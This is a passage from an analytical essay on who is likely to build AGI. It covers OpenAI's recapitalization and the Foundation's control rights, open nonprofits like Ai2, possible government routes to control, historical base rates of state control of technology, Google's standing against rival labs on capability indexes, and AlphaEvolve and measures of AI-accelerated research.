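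OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits. According to its *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest, all in ordinary shares that rise in value together. The Foundation will get extra shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI argued that the caps had suited a time when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "a world of many great AGI companies". The change could cost the nonprofit a great deal if OpenAI succeeds, because investors now keep all profit above the old caps, which would previously have gone to the nonprofit.

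On paper, the Foundation has strong control over the company, and this control doesn't depend on its 26% stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) explains that the Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell most of its business or, in most cases, issue other shares that carry votes on directors.

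The Foundation also has a safety committee that can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these among the conditions for allowing the deal.

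It is less clear whether the Foundation would use these powers. At the time of the deal, seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board, so most of them were overseeing a board they belonged to. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares, although it would have to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control.

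Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. It did try once, in November 2023, when its board fired Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep the company together without him, and the 2025 conditions don't solve that problem.

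Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without settling whether OpenAI had broken a legal promise to remain a charity. The jury had to consider whether the founders' messages to Musk had created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman had then violated it (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, concludes that OpenAI is now in practice a profit-seeking business with a charity as a shareholder.

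The OpenAI Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It couldn't easily use this wealth to build AGI on its own, because nearly all of it depends on OpenAI's value as a company. If OpenAI builds AGI first, a business with investors will have done the work, and Microsoft will have access to the technology under an agreement that runs until 2032, according to Fortune (2025). It makes sense to count that as industry building it first, even though a nonprofit appoints the company's directors.

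### Nonprofits that stayed nonprofit

Unlike OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, still develops its models as a nonprofit. It released its OLMo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, in late 2025. The larger one was trained on roughly six trillion tokens of text. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, its pretraining took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 1/400 of the number used to train Grok 4 a few months earlier.

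Ai2's models are unusually open. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba have published the parameters of many models but not the training text. Ai2 publishes the text, the training code, the logs and copies of the network from different stages of training, so outsiders can change one thing, rerun a stage and see what difference it makes. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, call the flagship version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the strongest reasoning model released this openly.

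That is a modest claim, because the biggest labs don't release models on these terms. The paper on the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), similarly reports results competitive with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, but only with versions of about the same size. OLMo 3 is clearly behind the best commercial models of its time on the mathematics scores in the AI Index. Because Ai2 publishes everything, the large labs could use any discovery it made as easily as they use a university's.

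Ai2 has also had to look for outside money. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years to build open models for science. That is slightly more than OpenAI's average daily compute budget for 2026, which is about $137 million.

EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted an open version of GPT-3. They assembled a large set of training text, the Pile, and in February 2022 released GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on chips that the cloud company CoreWeave provided. It was one of the largest open language models at the time, but it had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3, which was nearly two years old. EleutherAI set up a nonprofit institute in 2023 and now concentrates on studying how models work. The volunteers had shown that they could build the kind of model the leading labs built, though smaller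 and later, but keeping up has become far more expensive since then.

### How a government could become the builder

In July 2017 Musk forwarded Brockman an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Brockman replied with a three-step path for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "government project", for which he wrote two question marks instead of a date. The first two steps happened about a year later than he proposed.

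A government could also start its own project, with its own staff and computers, as the United States did for the atomic bomb. But it would probably find hiring harder than the Manhattan Project did, which could recruit many of its physicists from universities. Most of the people who know how to train a frontier model now work for companies that pay them very well, and those companies also control most of the chips.

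Taking over a company would be quicker, because the government would get the staff, the chips and the unfinished model together. The US government took control of the railways in December 1917 and ran them until 1920. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. The government could also lose the researchers, who can resign, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

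The government could instead leave a lab in private hands and make the important decisions itself, through contracts, security rules or emergency laws. The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump cancelled that executive order in 2025. The reporting rule didn't give the government control of the training runs, but a government that believed AGI was months away might go much further. Taking control of a private lab's decisions seems the most likely of the three routes, because a government can do it late without having built anything itself.

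### What governments have begun

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by an order in which he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Its aim is narrower than AGI. He directed the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers and scientific data and to train AI systems for research in areas such as nuclear fusion and new materials.

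In October 2025 the US Department of Energy, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It would have the computing power of perhaps 250,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months, but only about a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, is a private project that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other investors were to fund.

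The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The fund is less than half of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. The plan was for companies and researchers to share the machines, so a frontier training run would be as hard to schedule as it is on an academic supercomputer.

In January 2025, Chinese state investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), equal to about two months of OpenAI's budget. Local subsidies and public data centres make China's total public spending on AI larger and hard to measure. China's best-known models have come from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Chinese government can direct private companies more easily than the US government can, so it may see less need for a laboratory of its own.

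None of these programmes put one government team in charge of building AGI. Anthony's Metaculus question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) had 89 forecasters in October 2025. They expected somebody to start such a project in about November 2027.

### How often the US government has controlled major inventions

Another way to estimate the odds is to look at past technologies. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways listed important technologies from 1886 to 2023 that might resemble AGI because they had many uses, were ambitious goals of a scientific field, or had both civilian and military value. They include the computer and the first synthetic virus. An exploratory analysis of his list examined how often the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about a technology's development and deployment. This measure includes joint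 projects with companies but not ordinary regulation.

The list has 27.5 cases, and the government's share of them comes to 7.7, because some technologies had several developers. The base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases, is therefore 28%. Control was more common in some circumstances than in others:

| Group of technologies | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
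|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Lower cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Because AGI will probably be expensive, the analysis counted each high-cost case three times, which gave 31%. A case was high-cost if the project took a share of the economy that would be worth over a billion dollars today. A separate calculation gave 30% if the United States and China were in a cold war for the next ten years, and 20% if there was peace. Government employees usually finished the work on technologies under government control, and contractors completed only 22% of them.

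These percentages are fragile. If one of the five privately controlled high-cost projects had not been privately controlled, the 38% would have been 50%. The wartime figure actually compares the years from the First World War to the end of the Cold War with all other years, so something else about that period could explain the difference.

Critics have also objected to how the list assigns control. It counts the aeroplane as private because the Wright brothers didn't work for the government, although Boeing and Lockheed later built warplanes to government orders. It also counts the decoding of the human genome as outside government control, although the US government started, directed and largely funded the Human Genome Project. The analyst replied that the labels are approximate and that nobody knows which stage of AGI's development will turn out to be crucial. That reply is fair for the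 aeroplane, but the genome label is hard to defend, and correcting it would make government control look more common.

Companies can now afford projects that once only governments could. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.3% of American output in the years 1943 to 1945. Alphabet plans to spend about twice that share of today's output on capital projects in 2026, though only part of it is for AI research. High cost is therefore a weaker reason to expect government control than it was in 1943, and a 30% chance that the government runs the project from the start is probably too high. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that the first AGI's developers will belong to a government project. The chance that a government takes over a company's project near the end is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much warning officials get and how frightened they are by then.

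## Whether size helps: Google against OpenAI, Anthropic and others

Google has more chips, income and users than any other company that builds frontier models, but it has rarely had the best model. Between March 2023 and the start of August 2026, a Google model led Epoch AI's main index of AI ability for about 45 days, while OpenAI's models led for more than two and a half years. Google was well behind in mid-2026 and changed the head of its AI lab that August. By November it was close to Anthropic and OpenAI again.

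### Who has led since GPT-4

A single test is a poor way to compare models over several years, because new models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines more than 50 tests into one scale. Epoch AI fits a curve of this form to each test's results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. On a test with a = 0.2, a model five points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and a model ten points above it about 88%. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, using tests that several models took, so it can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one even if they have no test in common. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's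 GPT-5 at 150.

GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. No model since then has led for 100 days, and Epoch AI puts the median time in first place at about seven weeks. But the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. From April to November 2025, for example, four OpenAI models in a row held first place. The lead passed from one company to another nine times by the summer of 2026. Google led from late March to 16 April 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 18 November to 11 December 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro.

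The table shows each company's total days in first place, based on the release dates Epoch AI lists up to 2 August 2026. It also gives each lab's best score by that date and Epoch's estimate of its computing power at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Lab | Computing power | Best ECI score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | About 1,010 |
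| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 154.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | About 45 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | About 180 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 154.3 (Muse Spark 1.1) | 0 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 153.9 (Grok 4.5) | 0 |

Google DeepMind had about a third more computing power than Anthropic, but its best model was eight points behind.

Some of the changes in first place are based on differences too small to trust. Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, and both of Google's leads were under three points. Anthropic's lead in June 2026 depends on the edition of the index. An earlier edition puts GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5, and a later one puts it slightly behind. Companies can also train their models to do well on particular tests, and a lab that keeps its best model to itself will look weaker than it is. But none of these problems could make 45 days a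 long period of leadership.

### Google's slow start and its two leads

When OpenAI released GPT-4, Google was a long way behind. Its best model of May 2023, PaLM 2, scored about 115 on the ECI, compared with 126 for GPT-4. In December 2023 the newly merged Google DeepMind launched Gemini in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. Google said that Ultra scored 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and was the first model to beat human experts on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google launches Gemini, its 'newest and most capable AI model'*.

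That score made Gemini look better than the usual method did. Google got 90% by having Ultra write 32 attempts at each question and combining the answers. Google's own technical report showed that with the usual method, in which the model sees five examples and then answers each question once, Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Ultra also wasn't available to the public at launch. Gemini Pro, which was, scored about 117 on the ECI.

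By May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro was within two points of OpenAI's latest model. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The top score rose that day from 130 to almost 137. For most of the next five months, Google had the best non-reasoning model, but reasoning models scored higher. Google took the lead six months after o1-mini's release, with its own reasoning model.

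Google's lateness to this is a little surprising, since AlphaGo had learned by reinforcement learning in 2016. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo and later on Gemini, felt that Google was giving too little computing power to post-training, the stage after pretraining in which reinforcement learning takes place. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, 2026) that he left in 2024 to co-found the start-up ReflectionAI partly because it wasn't clear that Google would take the reinforcement learning path. He has a company to promote, but the timing supports his account, since OpenAI showed what the method could do for language models in 2024.

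### The gap in 2026

OpenAI took the lead back 23 days after Gemini 3 came out. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, with an ECI score just under 155, and had not released a better model by early August. OpenAI had passed that score in December, so by August Google was about eight months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, both from China, also scored slightly higher than any Google model, though within the margin of error.

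Google delayed a new flagship model by two months after internal tests showed it still trailed competitors in areas such as programming. *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, attributes this account to people familiar with the work. Google later shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and went straight to Gemini 4, United Daily News reported in October 2026.

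Two of these people blamed a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which left too few resources for programming. This mattered because programming tools had become one of the most profitable uses of AI, and a lab can use them to speed up its own research.

After Google's annual developer event in May, Sundar Pichai told interviewers that the company was deliberately putting usefulness ahead of cutting-edge advances, according to Mint's *Google vs OpenAI vs Anthropic*. But Google's leaders don't seem content with second place. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged hundreds of DeepMind staff to move faster. He was also pushing for more resources for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

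Alberto argues in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* that Google left the race on purpose. On this account, Demis Hassabis didn't believe that automating AI research with programming agents was the right way to reach AGI, so he steered Google towards world models, which learn how an environment changes and responds to actions. Alberto calls this informed speculation. Hassabis may well hold these views, but he had handed most of the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. Brin's campaign and the internal tests also suggest that Google was trying to build a strong programming model but hadn't succeeded.

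### From Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over Google DeepMind from Hassabis. Alphabet's shares fell 4% that day. Kavukcuoglu had founded DeepMind's deep learning team and later become its chief technology officer. In 2025 Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect, responsible for putting Gemini into the company's products.

The handover was a smaller change than it appeared from the headlines. Five people told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing model development for more than a year. If so, he was in charge both when Gemini 3 took the lead and when Google lost it, so it would be unfair to blame the 2026 gap mainly on Hassabis.

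Google was also moving control of Gemini to California. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the researchers from Google Brain and DeepMind had stayed on separate continents after the 2023 merger, which complicated decisions and annoyed people in both places. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View before his promotion. Sebastian Borgeaud, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper and heads an important programming project, moved there from Britain, while Hassabis stayed in London.

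One person told Reuters that managers at Google Cloud expected the change to ease their disputes with DeepMind over TPUs. Some researchers were less happy about it. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, the original technical leaders of Gemini, left that week to start a company together. People who worked under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to Gemini, and Google didn't immediately say what would happen to their projects.

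### Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the handover. Training and testing a frontier model usually takes months, so much of the work on Argon probably began before Kavukcuoglu's promotion. Three more versions followed. Google announced Carbon, for the hardest and longest tasks, on 28 October and released it widely on 10 November. Hydrogen, a faster and cheaper model, came out on 12 November, and Neon, intended as a middle option between Carbon and Hydrogen, on 18 November. Google dropped Argon from its main range after about seven weeks.

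Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Carbon ranked first in October with 59 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. The article mixes up several model names, and a one-point lead means little in any case.

Google's competitors soon released better models. When Neon came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a slightly revised version of the index with 65, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 62, Neon with 61 and Carbon with 60, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). In its headlines that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was second and that Neon was only a small improvement on Carbon. Neon came first on Artificial Analysis's separate index for programming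 agents, a real change for Google after its trouble with programming earlier in the year.

Some of Google's other claims about Neon seem overstated. Google said that Neon did tasks for about 40% less than Carbon, and for 32% less at its default setting. Artificial Analysis found a saving of about 17%, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. The tests may have used different settings.

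The number of releases also makes Google's progress look faster than it was. Playtech's *Google Gemini 4 are patru modele AI* reports that Hydrogen, the small model, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than Argon, which Google had introduced as its frontier model six weeks earlier. Carbon and Neon were the important advances, bringing Google from about eight months behind to a close third. The two indexes use different scales, though, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the gap Google closed.

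### How size gets in the way

Google's researchers have to share its AI chips, called TPUs, with search and with cloud customers. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that "every TPU has three suitors". By the spring of 2026, Google Cloud had more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver, and Pichai said the company was short of computing power in the near term. When chips are short, paying customers will usually get them ahead of speculative research projects.

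In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, a researcher at Google DeepMind, photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor competing models could tell. Dai wanted to build a system that understood images better, but he concluded that Google wouldn't give him enough chips and left to start a company, Elorian. He also recalls that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months to free chips for a large training run. Some people gave up their projects as a result.

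Google Brain used to give its researchers more freedom. Each received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price moved with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits, and borrowed from people who were asleep or on holiday, to run bigger experiments. Google still reserves some computing for individuals, but Dai says researchers who want more now tend to choose short projects that might improve the next Gemini.

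The purpose of the 2023 merger was to concentrate on Gemini. That is sensible if building AGI mostly means improving today's models, but it is a disadvantage if AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet. The transformer began as a side project that most people at Google didn't believe in, and a similar project would have more trouble getting chips today.

These accounts come mainly from people who left to start companies and have reason to make start-ups sound attractive. Google says it allocates computing power to its most important priorities. But it also tried to keep one researcher, Anna Goldie, by offering her more computing power, which suggests she didn't have enough before. Goldie left anyway and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence. She said that after raising $335 million, she had about as much computing power as Google had offered. That is plenty for a research team, but $335 million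 would not pay for one training run like Grok 4's.

Goldie also complained about management, saying that at her own company "I don't need to ask like 10 layers above me for permission". Four people told Reuters that Google's bureaucracy had made it release models more slowly than its competitors. The four Gemini 4 models came out within seven weeks, so Google can evidently move quickly when its leaders agree on what matters. It is too early to tell whether the change will last.

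Google's incentives may also lead it to protect search instead of disrupting it, as *Nothing Is On Fire At Google* (Dias, 2026) suggests. Dias points out that Microsoft, too, once had the data, chips and distribution to win at AI. Protecting search is a plausible reason for Google's delay before ChatGPT, but it explains the gap in 2026 less well. By then Google was already putting AI answers at the top of its search results, and it was weakest in programming, where a better model would not have hurt its advertising business. Search probably now hinders Google's AI work more by using up chips and managers' attention than by giving Google a reason to hold back.

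Google had lost several senior staff by the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, John Jumper to Anthropic and David Silver to his own start-up, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. After Dean and Vinyals left in August, Kavukcuoglu was Gemini's only joint leader still at Google, according to The Straits Times.

Google's size partly explains these departures. A researcher who joined Anthropic before it sold shares to the public could hope for a much bigger gain than Alphabet's shares were likely to bring, since a company worth trillions of dollars can't easily grow tenfold. But Alphabet's shares more than doubled in the year to May 2026, so its staff did well too. Many of them were also frustrated that Google had fallen behind, so departures can be a result of a weak position as well as a cause of one. Google improved its position within months of losing these people,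 although some of them had probably worked on the research behind Gemini 4.

### What size buys

Google's size has helped it most by letting it recover from mistakes. In the first quarter of 2026, while its models were falling behind, Alphabet made a net profit of $62.6 billion. An independent AI company that spent eight months behind the frontier would probably have lost customers and struggled to raise money for its next model. Google kept building data centres, and its own TPUs made this cheaper. Since ChatGPT's release, Google has caught up, or nearly caught up, three times, in early 2025, November 2025 and autumn 2026.

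Google can also put a new model in front of much of the world within days, because Search, Android, Chrome and YouTube each have more than two billion users. This brings in money and shows the company where the model fails, but it is less clear that it helps Google build AGI. Billions of short questions give a lab little information about how to make a system that can work on a hard problem for a week. Anthropic, which has far fewer users, got ahead of Google with the help of programmers who use its models for long tasks. According to Mint, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that people were willing to switch to Google's newest tools, but he gave no figures for users or market share.

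A large company can also pay for several lines of research at once. On the day it announced Carbon, Google introduced Genie 4, a world model that creates scenes, with sound, that people can explore and change. Google suggests using it to train robots and is looking into combining it with Gemini to improve planning. Genie 4 still loses track of its surroundings in long sessions and handles complicated physical interactions badly, according to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon and Genie 4 AI models*. If AGI needs world models, Google will have a head start over a company that has worked almost entirely on language and programming. Otherwise, it will have used chips on Genie that could have gone to Gemini.

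### Meta and xAI

Meta also has billions of users and a very profitable advertising business, and it spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025. Its open-weight model Llama 3.1 was only about a point behind the ECI leader in July 2024, but Llama 4 Maverick was more than 11 points behind in April 2025. That was partly because Maverick wasn't a reasoning model, but it also scored four points below a non-reasoning model that DeepSeek, a much smaller company, had released two weeks earlier.

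Meta then spent heavily to catch up, which got it out of serious trouble in about a year but has not yet put it in first place. It paid about $14 billion for a large stake in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new lab, and offered researchers at other companies huge pay packages. The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was six points behind the leader. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 came fourth on a private test of office work, behind two Anthropic models and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis. Meta's newer Muse Wonder scored 50 on the Intelligence Index when Carbon scored 59.

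xAI had no existing business to draw on. Musk launched it in July 2023, and the following year it built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in Memphis in what it said was 122 days. Grok 4, in July 2025, came within a point of the ECI leader. So a newcomer with enough money and chips could almost catch up with Google and OpenAI in two years. Staying there was harder. By July 2026, xAI's best model was more than eight points behind.

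Grok 4 also shows that compute alone can be a poor predictor of a model's quality. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a seventh of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok 4.

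### How much five labs can show

Ranking the five American labs by computing power gives the same order as ranking them by their best ECI scores in August 2026, except that Anthropic moves from third place in computing power to first in ECI score. This is weaker evidence that size helps than it looks, because with only five labs, chance alone would produce a match at least this close about 12% of the time. The labs also hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, so they aren't fully independent cases.

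Choosing only these five labs also makes size look more useful than it is. Amazon and Microsoft are among the world's richest companies and own enormous numbers of chips, yet neither has led the index. When Amazon released Nova Pro in December 2024, it was about 13 points behind the leader. Both have relied heavily on models from the independent labs they invested in. Moonshot and Alibaba matched Google in the summer of 2026, although Chinese companies together owned only about 5% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

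Google's size can't explain why it led in November 2025 but was eight months behind in August 2026, because it was about as large both times. The decisions that mattered were about where to put chips and people, first when OpenAI turned to reasoning and again when programming became important. OpenAI and Anthropic made better choices when they were far smaller than Google, but they had billions of dollars from larger companies to act on them.

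## Whether a lead grows or closes

The lead in AI has passed between labs many times since 2023. That might happen less often once AI systems become good at AI research, because the lab with the best model would also have the best help in building the next one. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all said in 2026 that AI was speeding up their work, but the speedup still seems too small to keep progress accelerating by itself. Competitors also copy each other's methods, hire each other's staff and train on answers from each other's models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the leading models by only about four months on average.

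### How AlphaEvolve improves Google's own systems

Google's best-documented example of AI improving AI is AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write better computer programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced it in May 2025. A person starts by giving it a description of the problem, a first program that works but may be crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle many times:

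1. It takes some of the better programs found so far from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Gemini proposes changes to the code. The fast Flash model supplies many ideas, and the stronger Pro model supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program, checks that it works and gives it a score.
4. The best working programs go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

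*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the process works like natural selection, with Gemini supplying the mutations and the evaluator's scores determining which survive. If the database kept only the top scorers, it could soon fill with near-copies of one program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve therefore preserves variety with methods such as evolving several populations separately.

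One problem Google gave AlphaEvolve was to speed up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini performs constantly during training. Chips do this by splitting the tables of numbers into smaller tiles, and the best split depends on the chip. AlphaEvolve had no description of the hardware and learned only from how long each version took to run, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). It found a split that made the multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

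The saving was much smaller than the speed-up because this operation had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time, and the slow parts that remain become the bottleneck. Still, a 1% saving on a $700 million training run is $7 million.

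AlphaEvolve also wrote a short rule for deciding which machine in Google's data centres should run each job. Google says the rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. That figure covers ordinary computers as well as AI chips, but if the same share applied to the AI chips alone, it would equal about 35,000 H100s. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google built the change into a new TPU after checking that the circuit still worked. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

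All of these problems have a score that a computer can calculate quickly. Much of AI research doesn't, because the only sure way to find out whether a new network design works at full size is to train a full-size network. People also have to write the scoring rules, which can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which goals and constraints led it to valid solutions.

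AlphaEvolve saves Google money, but it hasn't given Google a lasting lead. Its data-centre rule had been running for over a year when Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, but Google was still about eight months behind OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### What the labs report about their own pace

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times at the end of November 2026 that advances in recursive self-improvement had helped speed up Gemini's progress, Mint reports. He didn't say by how much. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also credited decisions DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no sudden change.

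Gemini 4's improvement could also have come from more compute, which would have made the model better even if no AI had helped to build it. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said in September that it was the company's largest pretraining run so far, according to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. Kilpatrick pointed to Google's frequent releases as a sign that AI was speeding up development, but a company can release more often without making faster progress.

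Anthropic has published an R&D Automation Index that uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task without a person. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That month, Claude worked at AL3 or above on more than 90% of the work and at AL5 on none of it.

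Anthropic used its own AI models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI judge AI's work, and that labs have no standard method for comparing their results. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude leads the easy tasks and people still do the hard ones, the hard ones may limit how fast the research advances.

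OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

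One person can set several agents working on the same problem and throw away most of the results, so the figure of 3.1 doesn't mean that agents do three quarters of the research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Measures of activity have risen much faster than estimates of progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. One likely reason is Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that haven't sped up limit the overall gain. Claude writes code so quickly that checking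 it has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### When the feedback would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or computers. In simplified notation, their condition is:

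r × p × c > 1

Here r is how strongly research effort improves algorithms. If r is 1, 10% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 10% more efficient, meaning a lab needs less compute for the same result. The term p is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The factor c converts gains in algorithmic efficiency back into ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

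They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then becomes p > 1/6.5, or about 15%. If a new model is one point better than the last and makes a lab's research 15% more productive, the lab's algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient. That adds about one point to the next model (0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1), so progress can sustain itself as each point leads to another.

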